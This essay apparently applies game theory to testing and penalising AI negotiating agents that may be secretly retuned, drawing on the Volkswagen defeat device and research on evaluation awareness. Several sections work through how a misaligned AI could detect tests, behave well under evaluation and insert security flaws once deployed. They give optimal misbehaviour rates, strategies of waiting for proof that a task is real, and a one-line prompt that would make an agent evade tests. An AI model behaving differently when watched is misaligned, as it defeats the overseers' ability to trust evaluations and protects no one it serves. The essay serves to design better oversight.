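Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch temporarily to a low-emission mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the case as a warning for AI evaluation.

In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked for these conditions using data such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to a September 2015 notice of violation from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the higher road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead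 guilty in the United States and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

In the model's terms, t was close to 1 in the laboratory, so regulators could not have deterred the company by running the same test more often. A huge potential penalty did not deter it either, because the official test had almost no chance of catching the cars. The road measurements worked because the software treated them as ordinary driving.

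Kovařík and colleagues list similar tricks. Some smartphones run faster when they detect a common benchmark. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them months later, when a firmware update took effect as HP had scheduled.

Such a switch can arise without anyone writing it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to keep digital organisms from replicating too fast by measuring their replication rate in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all others. A supplier that trains its agent on both profits and test results could produce a similar switch by accident.

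### When the agent is unsure

Volkswagen's software could detect with near certainty that it was in a laboratory, but an AI agent may have only weak clues that it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to examine how much such clues matter. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it for 10,000 real tasks. A misaligned assistant's goal is to insert security flaws into the real code, and it gains nothing if the company rejects it.

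If such an assistant inserted flaws at a fixed rate of 1%, the tests would almost certainly expose it. A perfect test record would therefore reduce the odds that the assistant is misaligned from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But this reasoning is unreliable if the assistant adapts to the tests.

With complete recognition, the assistant behaves perfectly in every test and inserts flaws afterwards. A perfect record then carries no information.

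If the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks, it has to misbehave at the same rate, q, in both. It chooses q to maximise the chance of passing multiplied by the number of flaws it can then insert, (1 − q)^1,000 × 10,000q. Its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the tests expose it 63% of the time. If it passes, it inserts only about ten flaws, so the tests limit the harm even when they catch nothing.

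The assistant does best never to act dishonestly if honest work also has enough value to it. By Kovařík and colleagues' formula, an honest task need only be worth about a thousandth as much as a dishonest one. A supplier is in this position if it earns an ordinary profit on honest sales, would lose the contract if its agent failed a test, and has an agent that cannot tell tests from sales.

In the intermediate case, some tasks contain proof that they are real or that they are tests, and the rest contain no clue. If real tasks contain such proof often enough, the assistant does best to behave well until it sees proof that a task is real. It then passes every test, however many the company runs. If the proof appears mostly in tests, its absence suggests that a task is real. The assistant may then misbehave whenever it sees no clue, so a test without a clue can catch it, and running more tests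 can help.

Waiting for proof that a task is real can be the assistant's best strategy even when such proof is rare. With the same 1,000 tests, waiting is best once more than about one real task in 1,000 contains proof, assuming that honest work is worth nothing to the assistant and the tests contain no clues. If 5% of real tasks contain proof, the assistant inserts about 500 flaws in 10,000 real tasks, 50 times as many as an assistant that has passed the tests but has no clues.

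The clues that are dangerous for the manufacturer are those that only a real deal contains, such as a purchase order number the supplier can verify or a deposit that has reached the supplier's bank. If these arrive before the agent quotes a price, the agent can wait for them before deciding how to behave. The manufacturer should send them only after the two sides have agreed on terms, so that the agent has to choose its behaviour while it is still unsure whether the deal is real.

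### Making the agent forget

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a tester that can control what an AI system remembers. The tester runs tests on copies of the system with identical memories, makes every test look like the real task, and decides from the results whether to use the system. The system knows how the tests work, but not whether it is in one or how many it has already taken, a condition game theorists call *imperfect recall*.

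Suppose a misaligned system gains 1 from a bad action in the real task, loses 1 from a good action and gets 0 if the tester rejects it. The tester uses it only if it behaves well in every test. A system that recognised the tests would always pass. A system with imperfect recall can't tell the tests from the real task, so it has to behave well with the same probability in both, even though good behaviour in the real task loses it 1. With one test, it does best to behave well 25% of the time, so it passes 25% of the time. Its chance of passing falls to 1.3% with five tests and 0.04% with ten.

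Chen and colleagues prove that a tester with enough tests can screen out misaligned systems almost perfectly, even if it cannot commit to a testing policy in advance. If it can commit, screening also works when the system sees noisy clues about whether a task is real. The tester may instead prefer to keep a misaligned system that behaves well most of the time. For example, a system that gains 19 from a bad action and loses 1 from a good one would accept up to 95% good behaviour in return for being used. But the tester can get the most good behaviour only if it commits in advance to how it will respond to the results.

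The manufacturer cannot impose imperfect recall, because it does not run the agent. A language model by itself keeps no record of past conversations, but the supplier can store them all and give the agent a summary of the customer's history. The supplier can also compare the manufacturer's messages with those of its other customers. To impose imperfect recall, the manufacturer would need the right to run copies of the agent on computers the supplier does not control. It would also need proof that these copies match the agent that handles real orders, because the supplier could hand over the declared version and keep using the retuned one.

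A random number of tests is more practical. Chen and colleagues show that it produces similar effects even if the system remembers everything, since the system still cannot tell whether the next task is a test. This works only if the tester can commit to the random plan, because an effective plan must sometimes deploy the system when a misaligned one would be sure to misbehave. Without that commitment, the tester does no better than if it had run no tests. The manufacturer's roulette wheel relies on the same uncertainty and also needs a binding promise. Its probes must look like real orders too, since a surprise date does not help if the first message reveals the test.

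### How well current models recognise tests

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from 2025 could tell realistic tests from real use. They collected records of UK AI Security Institute (AISI) staff using the coding agent Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and had another model simulate them in a detailed copy of the working environment. They then asked three Claude models which records came from a test. Most did worse than chance, and the best reached 62% accuracy.

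The models could still recognise tests that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. To explain why, they often cited the high stakes of the task rather than flaws in the simulation. A tester can copy an ordinary work setting more easily than it can make a rare, sensitive request look ordinary.

More recent models recognise tests more often. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. Four open-source models had AUC scores between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. But a model's answer can depend heavily on what it is asked. On two sets of tasks, GPT-5.4 gave scores above 0.89 when asked about the origin of a record but close to zero when asked about the motivation behind it.

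AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

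#### From suspicion to different behaviour

A rate of 96% does not mean that t = 0.96, because an agent may suspect a test and behave as it would have anyway. Souly and colleagues often saw models mention a possible test and later reason confidently as if the task were real. In their scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Such counts can also be too low. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not read its reasoning.

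Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its results, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. All six models they compared did worse in tests than in comparable real use. If a negotiating agent behaved the same way, a probe could make an honest supplier look guilty.

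Newer models may react more to being told that they are in a test. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate from 57% to 53%.

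These figures correspond to t = 0.79 for Fable 5.2 and 0.07 for Fable 5.1, if every reduction in cheating reflects a switch to good behaviour. With t = 0.07, the manufacturer would have to test in 43% of weeks instead of 40%. With t = 0.79, a test of power 0.5 would not deter the supplier even if the manufacturer ran it every week. The experiment used one artificial task and an explicit announcement, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They therefore show how much t can differ between models but do not establish its value in a negotiation.

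Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to examine how its suspicion of being tested related to its actions. These readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), who quotes these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

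All these studies measure how models behave when no owner has encouraged them to act differently in tests. A supplier that wants to evade tests can add one line to the prompt telling the agent to follow the declared policy whenever it suspects a test. For a hostile supplier, t can then be as high as the agent's ability to recognise tests allows.

#### The cost of false suspicion

When the agent mistakes a real deal for a test, the supplier loses the extra profit on that deal. Suppose the agent distinguishes probes from real deals with an AUC of 0.8, close to that of the open-source models in *EvalDetectBench*, and its suspicion scores for the two follow bell curves of equal width. The supplier sets the score at which the agent returns to the declared policy. The table assumes that the manufacturer tests every week with a power of 0.5.

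| Probes the agent recognises | Real deals it mistakes for probes | Supplier's average from retuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −30 |
| 60% | 17% | −2.8 |
| 80% | 36% | +3.5 |
| 90% | 54% | +4.8 |
| 95% | 68% | +4.3 |

The supplier does best with a very cautious agent, which charges the higher price only when it is fairly sure that the deal is real. Even if the test caught every retuned agent that failed to recognise it, the supplier could earn a little over 2 a week by making the agent more cautious still. So mediocre recognition is enough to defeat weekly testing at this penalty. But the tests limit the damage, because the agent follows the declared policy in more than half of the real deals and the supplier's profit falls from 20 a week to about 5.

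A real negotiating agent's AUC probably differs from the one in the example. The models in the benchmark judged whole records, whereas an agent has to decide during the conversation. But the supplier could train a classifier on its own customers' messages, and that classifier might detect probes better than a general model does.

### Making probes look like ordinary business

The manufacturer can build its probes as the AISI researchers did, from records of real work. It could take a negotiation from last year, change the quantities and dates, and send it from the usual account at the usual hour. The messages should vary as much as its buyers' real messages do, because a script that produces the same paragraph every time is easy to recognise.

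Earlier calculations favoured probes about urgent orders, where the supplier gains most from a change. A sudden run of urgent orders may look suspicious, but the supplier profits only if the agent can tell false urgent orders from real ones. An agent that treated every urgent order as a test would charge the declared price on the real ones too, which is what the manufacturer wants.

Disguising tests costs money. A customer that often negotiates but never buys soon stands out, so the manufacturer may have to complete some purchases and find a use for the components. Suppose this raises the fixed cost of a test from the earlier $50 to $500, and the agent never sees through the disguise. The cheapest plan that deters the supplier then costs $136 a week. Undisguised tests cost $31 a week if the agent recognises none of them and $78 if it recognises 60%. They become as expensive as disguised tests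 when it recognises about 76%, and above 80% they cannot deter the supplier at any price.

### Testing through ordinary-looking customers

The manufacturer can also hide who is asking by testing through other firms' accounts. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) analyses this approach for a registry through which AI agents find each other and get permission to make contact. Because an attacker might take over the registry, auditors pose as users and send requests whose correct answers they already know. For example, an auditor registers an agent, cancels the registration and then tries to reach the agent. If the attempt succeeds, the registry has broken its rules.

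Let α be the probability that the registry misbehaves on a given request and q the probability that a check then detects it. If auditors make m independent checks in each cycle, and a cycle lasts for a time δ, the chance of detection per cycle and the expected time until detection are

s = 1 − (1 − αq)^m and δ/s.

The formula holds only if the registry cannot distinguish auditors from users. If it can sometimes recognise auditors, q falls to q(1 − t), just as w does in the weekly game. In an example with four checks every 15 seconds, each certain to detect misbehaviour, an attacker must misbehave on fewer than 1% of requests to have a 90% chance of lasting one minute.

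For the trading firms, α is the share of customers for whom the supplier has retuned its agent. Suppose four disguised customers test the agent each week, each with q = 0.5. The expected time until detection is 5.4 weeks if the supplier has retuned the agent for a random 10% of customers, and about 50 weeks if it has retuned it for 1%. The manufacturer needs new accounts each week, because an account that the supplier has left alone will keep receiving the declared policy.

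If the supplier has retuned the agent only for the manufacturer, the disguised customers will never find the change. To find it, the manufacturer has to send probes from its own account that look like its real orders.

Passing as an ordinary user also takes more than a false name. Laws and colleagues recommend that auditors use the same software and public interfaces as ordinary users, avoid special credentials, connect from typical networks and vary their timing. A supplier of industrial parts may ask for company registration, credit references and a delivery address. The manufacturer could pay an established purchasing agent to run the tests, although the supplier's terms may forbid this.

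### Checking the record of real deals

An agent cannot evade a check of its real deals by recognising it, because it can pass only by following its declared policy when money is at stake. For the manufacturer, this is like measuring a car's emissions on the road. The manufacturer already has the messages and prices from its own negotiations, so it can run the check without placing false orders and can detect a change aimed only at itself.

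But real deals arrive slowly. In the earlier example, detecting a fall in the agent's concession rate from 50% to 40% took about 149 replies. If each weekly negotiation contains ten replies that the manufacturer can score, collecting that many takes about 15 weeks. That is just within the 16-week limit for deterring a change worth 5 a week, but too slow for one worth 20, where the limit is four weeks.

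The manufacturer also has less control over the comparison in real trade. In a probe it can hold everything constant except the deadline, but a real urgent order may cost more because steel prices rose that week. The contract could reduce this problem by giving an outside auditor access to the supplier's records of its costs and its deals with other customers. Laws and colleagues' system for monitoring the registry similarly compares complete logs of requests and answers with the contents of the database. This monitoring reduced the number of requests the registry could handle by about 5%, compared with about 15% for the disguised audits. It depends on logs that the registry cannot falsify, and the two firms would need the same protection for the supplier's records.

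The manufacturer can learn most by comparing probes with real deals. If the agent adds nothing for urgency in the probes but 8% in similar real orders, the gap suggests that it recognises the probes, just as the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions suggested that its cars recognised the tests. Such a gap may not mean cheating, though, since Hsu and Arnesen's models also behaved differently in tests and in real use. The manufacturer should first ask for the agent's instructions and routing rules, where a deliberate switch would probably appear.

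## Penalties between rivals

The trading example assumed a penalty of 80 without specifying who would impose it. A tax office can fine an offender, but the manufacturer has no such power over its supplier. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, point out that besides fines, penalties can include extra bureaucracy, a damaged reputation, limits on trade or lost access to resources. Between two rivals, the penalty can be contract damages, a forfeited deposit, lost business with other customers or an end to their dealings.

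To collect damages, the manufacturer needs proof, a court or arbitrator, and a supplier that can pay. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, explain that private lawsuits are appropriate for breaches of contract because the victim knows who committed the breach. The manufacturer knows whom it would sue, but not whether a breach has happened. Two rival states usually have no court that can force either to pay.

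A deposit avoids the problem of collecting a penalty. The supplier places 80 with an escrow agent before trade starts, which costs it about 4 a year in lost interest at a rate of 5%. But if the manufacturer receives the deposit whenever a test reports a change, it can profit from false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 5%, each test of an honest supplier earns the manufacturer 4 on average and costs it 1, so it would test as often as possible. Wagner and Knoepfle rule out this motive by assuming that the inspecting side gains nothing from fines. If the manufacturer does receive the deposit, the contract can require a second check that brings the overall false alarm rate below 1.25%, so that testing an honest supplier loses money on average.

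A good reputation is worth more to a supplier with more customers. If a published finding drives away one in ten of a supplier's 20 other customers, each worth 95, the supplier loses 190. A supplier with only one other customer loses 9.5 on average. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, doubt that contract terms and reputation are enough to protect buyers of AI services. They argue that firms have often broken contracts and risked their reputations when the incentive was strong, and that many AI providers are small and have little reputation to lose. An accusation also drives other customers away only if they believe it, and they know that the manufacturer might use it to bargain for lower prices.

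### Ending the relationship

The manufacturer can stop trading without proof or anyone's permission. Suppose the trade earns the supplier 5 a week more than it could earn elsewhere, and the supplier values each week at 0.95 of the week before, mainly because the trade might end for other reasons. Its future trade is then worth

5 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 5 × 0.95/0.05 = 95.

If leaving is the only sanction, the penalty cannot exceed 95. The cap depends heavily on how much the supplier values the future.

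| Value of next week relative to this week | Largest penalty | Deterrence threshold for a gain of 20 | Weeks with a test (power 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 31% | 62% |
| 0.95 | 95 | 17% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 495 | 4% | 8% |

The cap also shrinks as a contract nears its end. The supplier loses 38 by leaving with ten weeks of trade left, and nothing by leaving in the final week. Short contracts limit how much the supplier can earn from a small, lasting change, but they need a deposit to cover the last weeks.

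Leaving hurts the manufacturer too. Suppose the trade is worth 3 a week to the manufacturer, or 57 in total. If it left after discovering the change and correcting the price, it would lose that 57 and recover nothing. The supplier would lose 95, so it has a strong reason to offer compensation. Continuing to trade is worth 152 to the two firms combined. If they split that equally, each ends up with 76, so the supplier pays the manufacturer 19.

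A supplier that expects this settlement faces a penalty of 19 instead of 95. The deterrence threshold rises to 51%, so a test with a power of 0.5 cannot deter the supplier even if the manufacturer runs it every week. Under equal splitting, the payment is half the difference between what the two sides would lose, so a manufacturer that would lose as much as the supplier gets nothing. If the manufacturer has a second supplier ready and loses nothing by switching, the payment rises to 47.5, and testing in 59% of weeks is enough to deter the supplier.

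A milder threat can be easier to believe. After discovering a change, the manufacturer could keep buying but stop revealing its deadlines and resume collecting quotes. A manufacturer that expects more retuning would want to do this anyway. If this response reduces the supplier's profit from 5 to 2 a week, the penalty is 57, and testing in 52% of weeks deters the supplier. The two firms could still negotiate a return to trust, but the manufacturer has reason to refuse a quick settlement if its other suppliers are watching.

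### Could a huge penalty replace testing?

Becker's 1968 essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), is the classic source for the argument that large penalties can replace costly detection. As described earlier, Becker assumes that offenders weigh the gain against the expected penalty, so a larger penalty can make up for a smaller chance of conviction. Catching offenders is expensive, and in 1965 US authorities spent about $2,000 for each person they arrested for a major felony. A larger fine costs society almost nothing, because the money only changes hands. On these premises, a government should raise fines and spend less on detection.

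In the trading example, a penalty of 1,980, or about $2 million, lowers the deterrence threshold from 20% to 1%. A manufacturer that commits to its testing rate could then test about once a year instead of in 40% of weeks, which would save it about $20,000 a year. Another tenfold increase in the penalty would save it only about $900 more. Huge penalties are therefore harder to justify when tests are cheap, because they save less money on testing.

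The argument also assumes that the offender can pay. Polinsky and Shavell note that a fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth, so a poor offender may be underdeterred. A supplier with assets worth 500 can pay at most 500, whatever the contract states. If the manufacturer relied on the nominal penalty of 1,980 and tested in 2% of weeks, the supplier would still make an average profit of almost 15 a week from retuning. To deter it, the manufacturer would have to test in nearly 8% of weeks. A supplier can make the problem worse by trading through a subsidiary with few assets.

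Another objection is that a rival could be punished for an undisclosed change it didn't make. The next table assumes that the test has a 5% false alarm rate and that every alarm leads to the full penalty.

| Penalty | Weeks with a test needed to deter | Average time between wrongful penalties | Honest supplier's average loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 43% | 46 weeks | 1.7 |
| 1,980 | 2.2% | 17 years | 2.2 |
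| 19,980 | 0.22% | 173 years | 2.2 |

The average loss hardly changes, because rarer testing offsets the larger penalty. But an honest supplier can plan for a loss of $80,000 about once a year, whereas a single wrongful penalty of $2 million could bankrupt it. A careful supplier would demand a higher price for accepting that risk, or refuse the contract.

Someone must also be willing to impose the penalty. An arbitrator may hesitate to ruin a company over a change that earned it $20,000, and courts in England and the United States can refuse to enforce agreed damages that are far out of proportion. If the arbitrator is less than 4% likely to impose the penalty of 1,980, that penalty deters the supplier less than a penalty of 80 that is sure to be imposed.

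Even the premise about expected value is uncertain. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the chance of conviction affects crime more than changing the punishment. A firm close to bankruptcy would fit this view, because it has little left to lose from a larger fine but can still lose its profits if the manufacturer catches it.

### Punishing on statistical evidence

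In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), the players of a repeated game agree to choose their actions with certain probabilities. Each player sees the others' actions but not the probabilities behind them, so players can't be sure that a rival has kept the agreement. They continually test each other's actions and switch permanently to punishment once a test finds enough evidence of a deviation.

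The punishment is an equilibrium of the single-round game, so no player can gain by abandoning it alone. A harsher punishment would need extra incentives for the players who carry it out.

Like the sequential tests described earlier, the *anytime* version keeps a running product, but it estimates the rival's new behaviour from past actions. Suppose the supplier's agent has agreed to concede in 50% of replies and has so far conceded twice and refused eight times. After a small correction for limited data, the estimated refusal rate is 75%. If the next reply is a refusal, the test multiplies the product by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. If it is a concession, the test multiplies the product by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Punishment starts when the product reaches 20, the limit used earlier for a 5% false alarm rate.

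The longer detection takes, the more the supplier must care about the future for the threat to work. If honest trade earns it 5 a week, retuning 10 and punishment 0, and each week is worth 0.95 of the one before, the threat deters it only if detection takes no more than about 13 weeks. (This ignores false alarms.)

Capitaine and colleagues prove that the anytime test detects deviations only when they are stationary, meaning that the rival deviates in the same way from the start. This guarantee does not cover a rival that changes its agent only occasionally. The batch version divides the game into blocks, compares the frequency of each action within a block to the agreed one, and ignores earlier blocks. It covers every kind of deviation, but each new block brings another chance of a false alarm, so the players are certain to punish someone wrongly if the game continues long enough.

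Suppose the manufacturer can score ten replies a week, and the supplier stays honest for 1,000 replies, or about two years. The supplier then lowers its concession rate from 50% to 30% for ten weeks. The anytime estimate still mostly reflects the long honest record, so the product typically ends at about 0.08, far below the threshold of 20. Now suppose a batch test on those 100 replies raises an alarm at 37 or fewer concessions, or at 63 or more. It catches the change about 95% of the time, but it also has a 1.2% chance of a false alarm in each block, so an honest supplier has a 47% chance of being wrongly punished within ten years.

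Suppose the supplier retunes only one week in ten. The chance of an alarm in a ten-week block is about 2%, barely more than for an honest supplier. The batch version still limits the damage, because a supplier that avoids detection can shift its average behaviour only slightly. However, this protection depends on every round having the same payoffs. If the supplier retunes in the week of the year's largest order, a small shift in the average can hide a large gain. The manufacturer should therefore test its most valuable orders separately.

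The theory is also far from practical use. For two players with two actions each, and a tolerance of 0.1 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the formula in *Test-then-Punish* requires blocks of about 1.1 million rounds. The proof uses conservative bounds, so shorter blocks may work, but the theorem does not cover blocks as short as the ones above.

### From an alarm to proof

An alarm that justifies closer attention may be too weak to justify a penalty. In the equilibrium without commitment, the supplier retunes its agent in 4% of weeks. If a test with 50% power and a 5% false alarm rate reports a change, the probability that the supplier has retuned the agent is 29%. A civil court in England or the United States usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, so one alarm would not be enough. A second independent alarm raises the probability to 81%, and a third raises it to 98%.

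Repeating the test rules out a chance alarm but not a routine update, which would trigger the test every time. Suppose the supplier's agent has innocent changes in 1.7% of weeks, the rate in the log-probability study, and an infallible test detects a change this week. If the supplier deliberately retunes the agent in 4% of weeks, the probability that the change was deliberate is 71%. If better testing has deterred the supplier and reduced retuning to 0.5% of weeks, the probability falls to 23%, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a deliberate change when deterrence is more effective.

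The standard of proof also affects how much the manufacturer must test, because it collects no damages for a change it detects but cannot prove. If it can prove only 60% of the changes it detects, it must test in 67% of weeks instead of 40%. Weaker evidence is still enough for it to go back to collecting quotes.

Some institutions do punish on statistical evidence. Capitaine and colleagues cite the Athlete Biological Passport, which tracks a professional athlete's blood and other markers over time. Officials impose sanctions when the record makes clean behaviour sufficiently unlikely. The two firms could similarly agree in advance on the test, how much evidence it must produce and who will arbitrate. If the test raised an alarm, the arbitrator could first inspect the agent's instructions and change log, and the supplier would forfeit its deposit only if the arbitrator found a harmful change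 there.

### A duty to announce changes

A contract can make proof easier by requiring the supplier to announce every change to its agent. The manufacturer then only has to show that the agent changed without an announcement, not that the supplier meant harm. The supplier also can't excuse an unannounced change as a routine update, because it had to announce those too. But a supplier that rents its model may not know when the provider changes it, so it has to use a fixed version of the model or run its own tests.

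The supplier will report a problem only if keeping quiet would cost it more. Suppose it finds that an update has made its agent overcharge for urgent orders, which would earn it 20 this week. If the manufacturer tests in 60% of weeks, keeping quiet costs the supplier 10 on average, so it would accept a fine of up to 10 for reporting the problem at once. If the manufacturer tests in only 40% of weeks, keeping quiet costs the supplier nothing on average, and even a small fine would discourage a report. The supplier should also have to repay whatever the change has already earned, because otherwise it could retune its agent on purpose, collect the profit and then report the change.

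Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, analyse such reports over time. (This is the published version of Wagner and Knoepfle's paper; Peter Wagner now publishes as Peter Achim.) The supplier, who is the agent in this model, can make compliance more likely through effort but cannot guarantee it. It sees whether it is complying and reports this to an inspector, who can check at a cost. The supplier can always leave, which limits how severely the inspector can punish it.

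In the inspector's best equilibrium, a supplier that reports compliance pays no fines but faces regular inspections. A supplier that reports a breach pays a lump sum and then a weekly fine, and inspections stop until it complies again. If an inspection exposes a false report, the supplier pays the maximum fine. The lump sum grows with the time since the last inspection, so the supplier cannot gain by delaying its report in the hope of fixing the problem before the next inspection.

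Suppose, for example, that the supplier would lose 95 by leaving, discounts at 5% a week and spends 1 a week on keeping its agent compliant. An event that can change the agent's compliance occurs every ten weeks on average, and if the supplier makes full effort, the agent complies after 90% of these events. Achim and Knoepfle's formulas give the following results for fixed inspection dates and for random dates that the inspector has committed to.

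| | Fixed dates, no commitment | Random dates, with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Time between inspections of a supplier that reports compliance | 12 weeks | 37 weeks on average |
| Lump sum for reporting a breach | Rises from 0 to 58 before the next inspection | None |
| Weekly fine until compliance returns | 1.8 | 1.7 |

If the inspector cannot commit to carrying out inspections, it needs fixed dates so that the supplier can see at once when it skips one. The supplier would then stop making an effort and leave, which gives the inspector a reason to keep inspecting even though it expects every report to be true. With random dates, the supplier could not tell whether the inspector had skipped an inspection or the draw had not called for one.

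Compliance changes slowly in this model, so an inspection also reveals something about past effort. This makes full compliance possible without commitment. If such events occur every week instead of every ten weeks, inspections on fixed dates must come every 3.6 weeks, while random inspections can average 61 weeks apart. Fixed dates may therefore encourage reports of lasting accidents, but, as shown earlier, they do not deter changes that the supplier can quickly reverse.

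The US Environmental Protection Agency offers reduced penalties to firms that promptly disclose violations they find themselves. Achim and Knoepfle also describe a case in which a regulator relied on a company's assurances without enough checks. By 2018, Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work, and two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. A congressional investigation largely blamed the crashes on inadequate oversight by the aviation regulator.

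### Probation instead of termination

A temporary punishment is easier to carry out than a permanent break, and it does less damage when the evidence is wrong. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a sender who may deceive a receiver, who may give up some payoff to check. Both sides see each check, but a deception stays hidden unless the receiver checks in that period. The receiver checks less as it grows more confident that the sender is honest, and the sender deceives less when it believes the receiver is vigilant.

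In the basic model, the relationship ends when the receiver catches a deception. In a variant, the receiver checks every period during a fixed probation, and then normal trade resumes. Lukyanov argues that a probation of suitable length can, without payments between the two sides, produce the same decisions about when to check and when to deceive.

The proof does not establish an exact match. Lukyanov's condition for a sender who is indifferent about deceiving under termination subtracts a continuation value that the paper's own payoff equation does not support. Without that term, termination is a harsher punishment than any finite probation with the same checking. Still, a long probation can come close. If the supplier earns nothing for T weeks and then returns to a profit of 5 a week, it loses

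95 × (1 − 0.95^T).

A probation of 13 weeks costs it 46, and one of 36 weeks costs it 80, the penalty in the original example.

Extra checks alone would not have this effect on the supplier. In Lukyanov's model, a sender earns money only by deceiving, so constant checks remove all of its profit. The supplier also earns money from honest sales, which checks do not reduce, so the manufacturer would have to cut its orders during probation as well. Probation also suits the batch test because the test will eventually flag an honest supplier. With a false alarm rate of 1.2% per ten-week block, an honest supplier would go on probation about once in 16 years but would not lose the contract.

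### Reducing the gain

The manufacturer can reduce the supplier's gain instead of raising the penalty. If a price cap lowers the gain from 20 to 8, the manufacturer needs to test in only 18% of weeks. A higher penalty would have the same effect if it rose from 80 to 200, but only if the supplier can pay it and someone will enforce it.

Artola Velasco and colleagues show how a pricing rule can completely remove a provider's gain from overstating the number of tokens. Most AI providers charge per token, but the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider could bill for four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees only the word and cannot tell which tokens the model produced.

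Requiring providers to publish the probability of each token makes overcharging harder but does not prevent it. Finding the longest plausible way to split a text into tokens is computationally hard, but the researchers' simple shortcut still raised bills for one Llama model by up to 11.2%. The overcharge fell to 1.8% or 0.28% when the provider's settings allowed fewer unlikely tokens.

The researchers prove that when a bill is the sum of a price for each token, the provider has no incentive to misreport tokens only if each token's price is the sum of fixed prices for its characters. The simplest such rule charges the same for every character, so "Damascus" costs the same however the provider splits it into tokens. The provider then gains nothing from this kind of misreporting, so customers don't need tests or penalties to deter it.

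Under the rule, honest providers' expenses still depend on the number of tokens. A provider can keep its average profit margin by setting the price per character at the old price per token times the average number of tokens per character, but it would then lose money on some answers, especially in languages other than English. In the experiment with the Llama model, between 92% and 94% of answers remained profitable.

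Charging by the character does not stop a provider from making its model write longer answers, the change Harris and colleagues studied in their auditing experiment. The two trading firms would face the same limitation. A fixed surcharge for urgent orders would remove the profit from secretly raising it, but the supplier could still retune its agent to offer slower delivery or worse payment terms. An honest supplier would also lose money whenever a rush order cost more than the surcharge. The manufacturer should therefore fix the terms on which a hidden change would earn the most and concentrate its tests on the rest.
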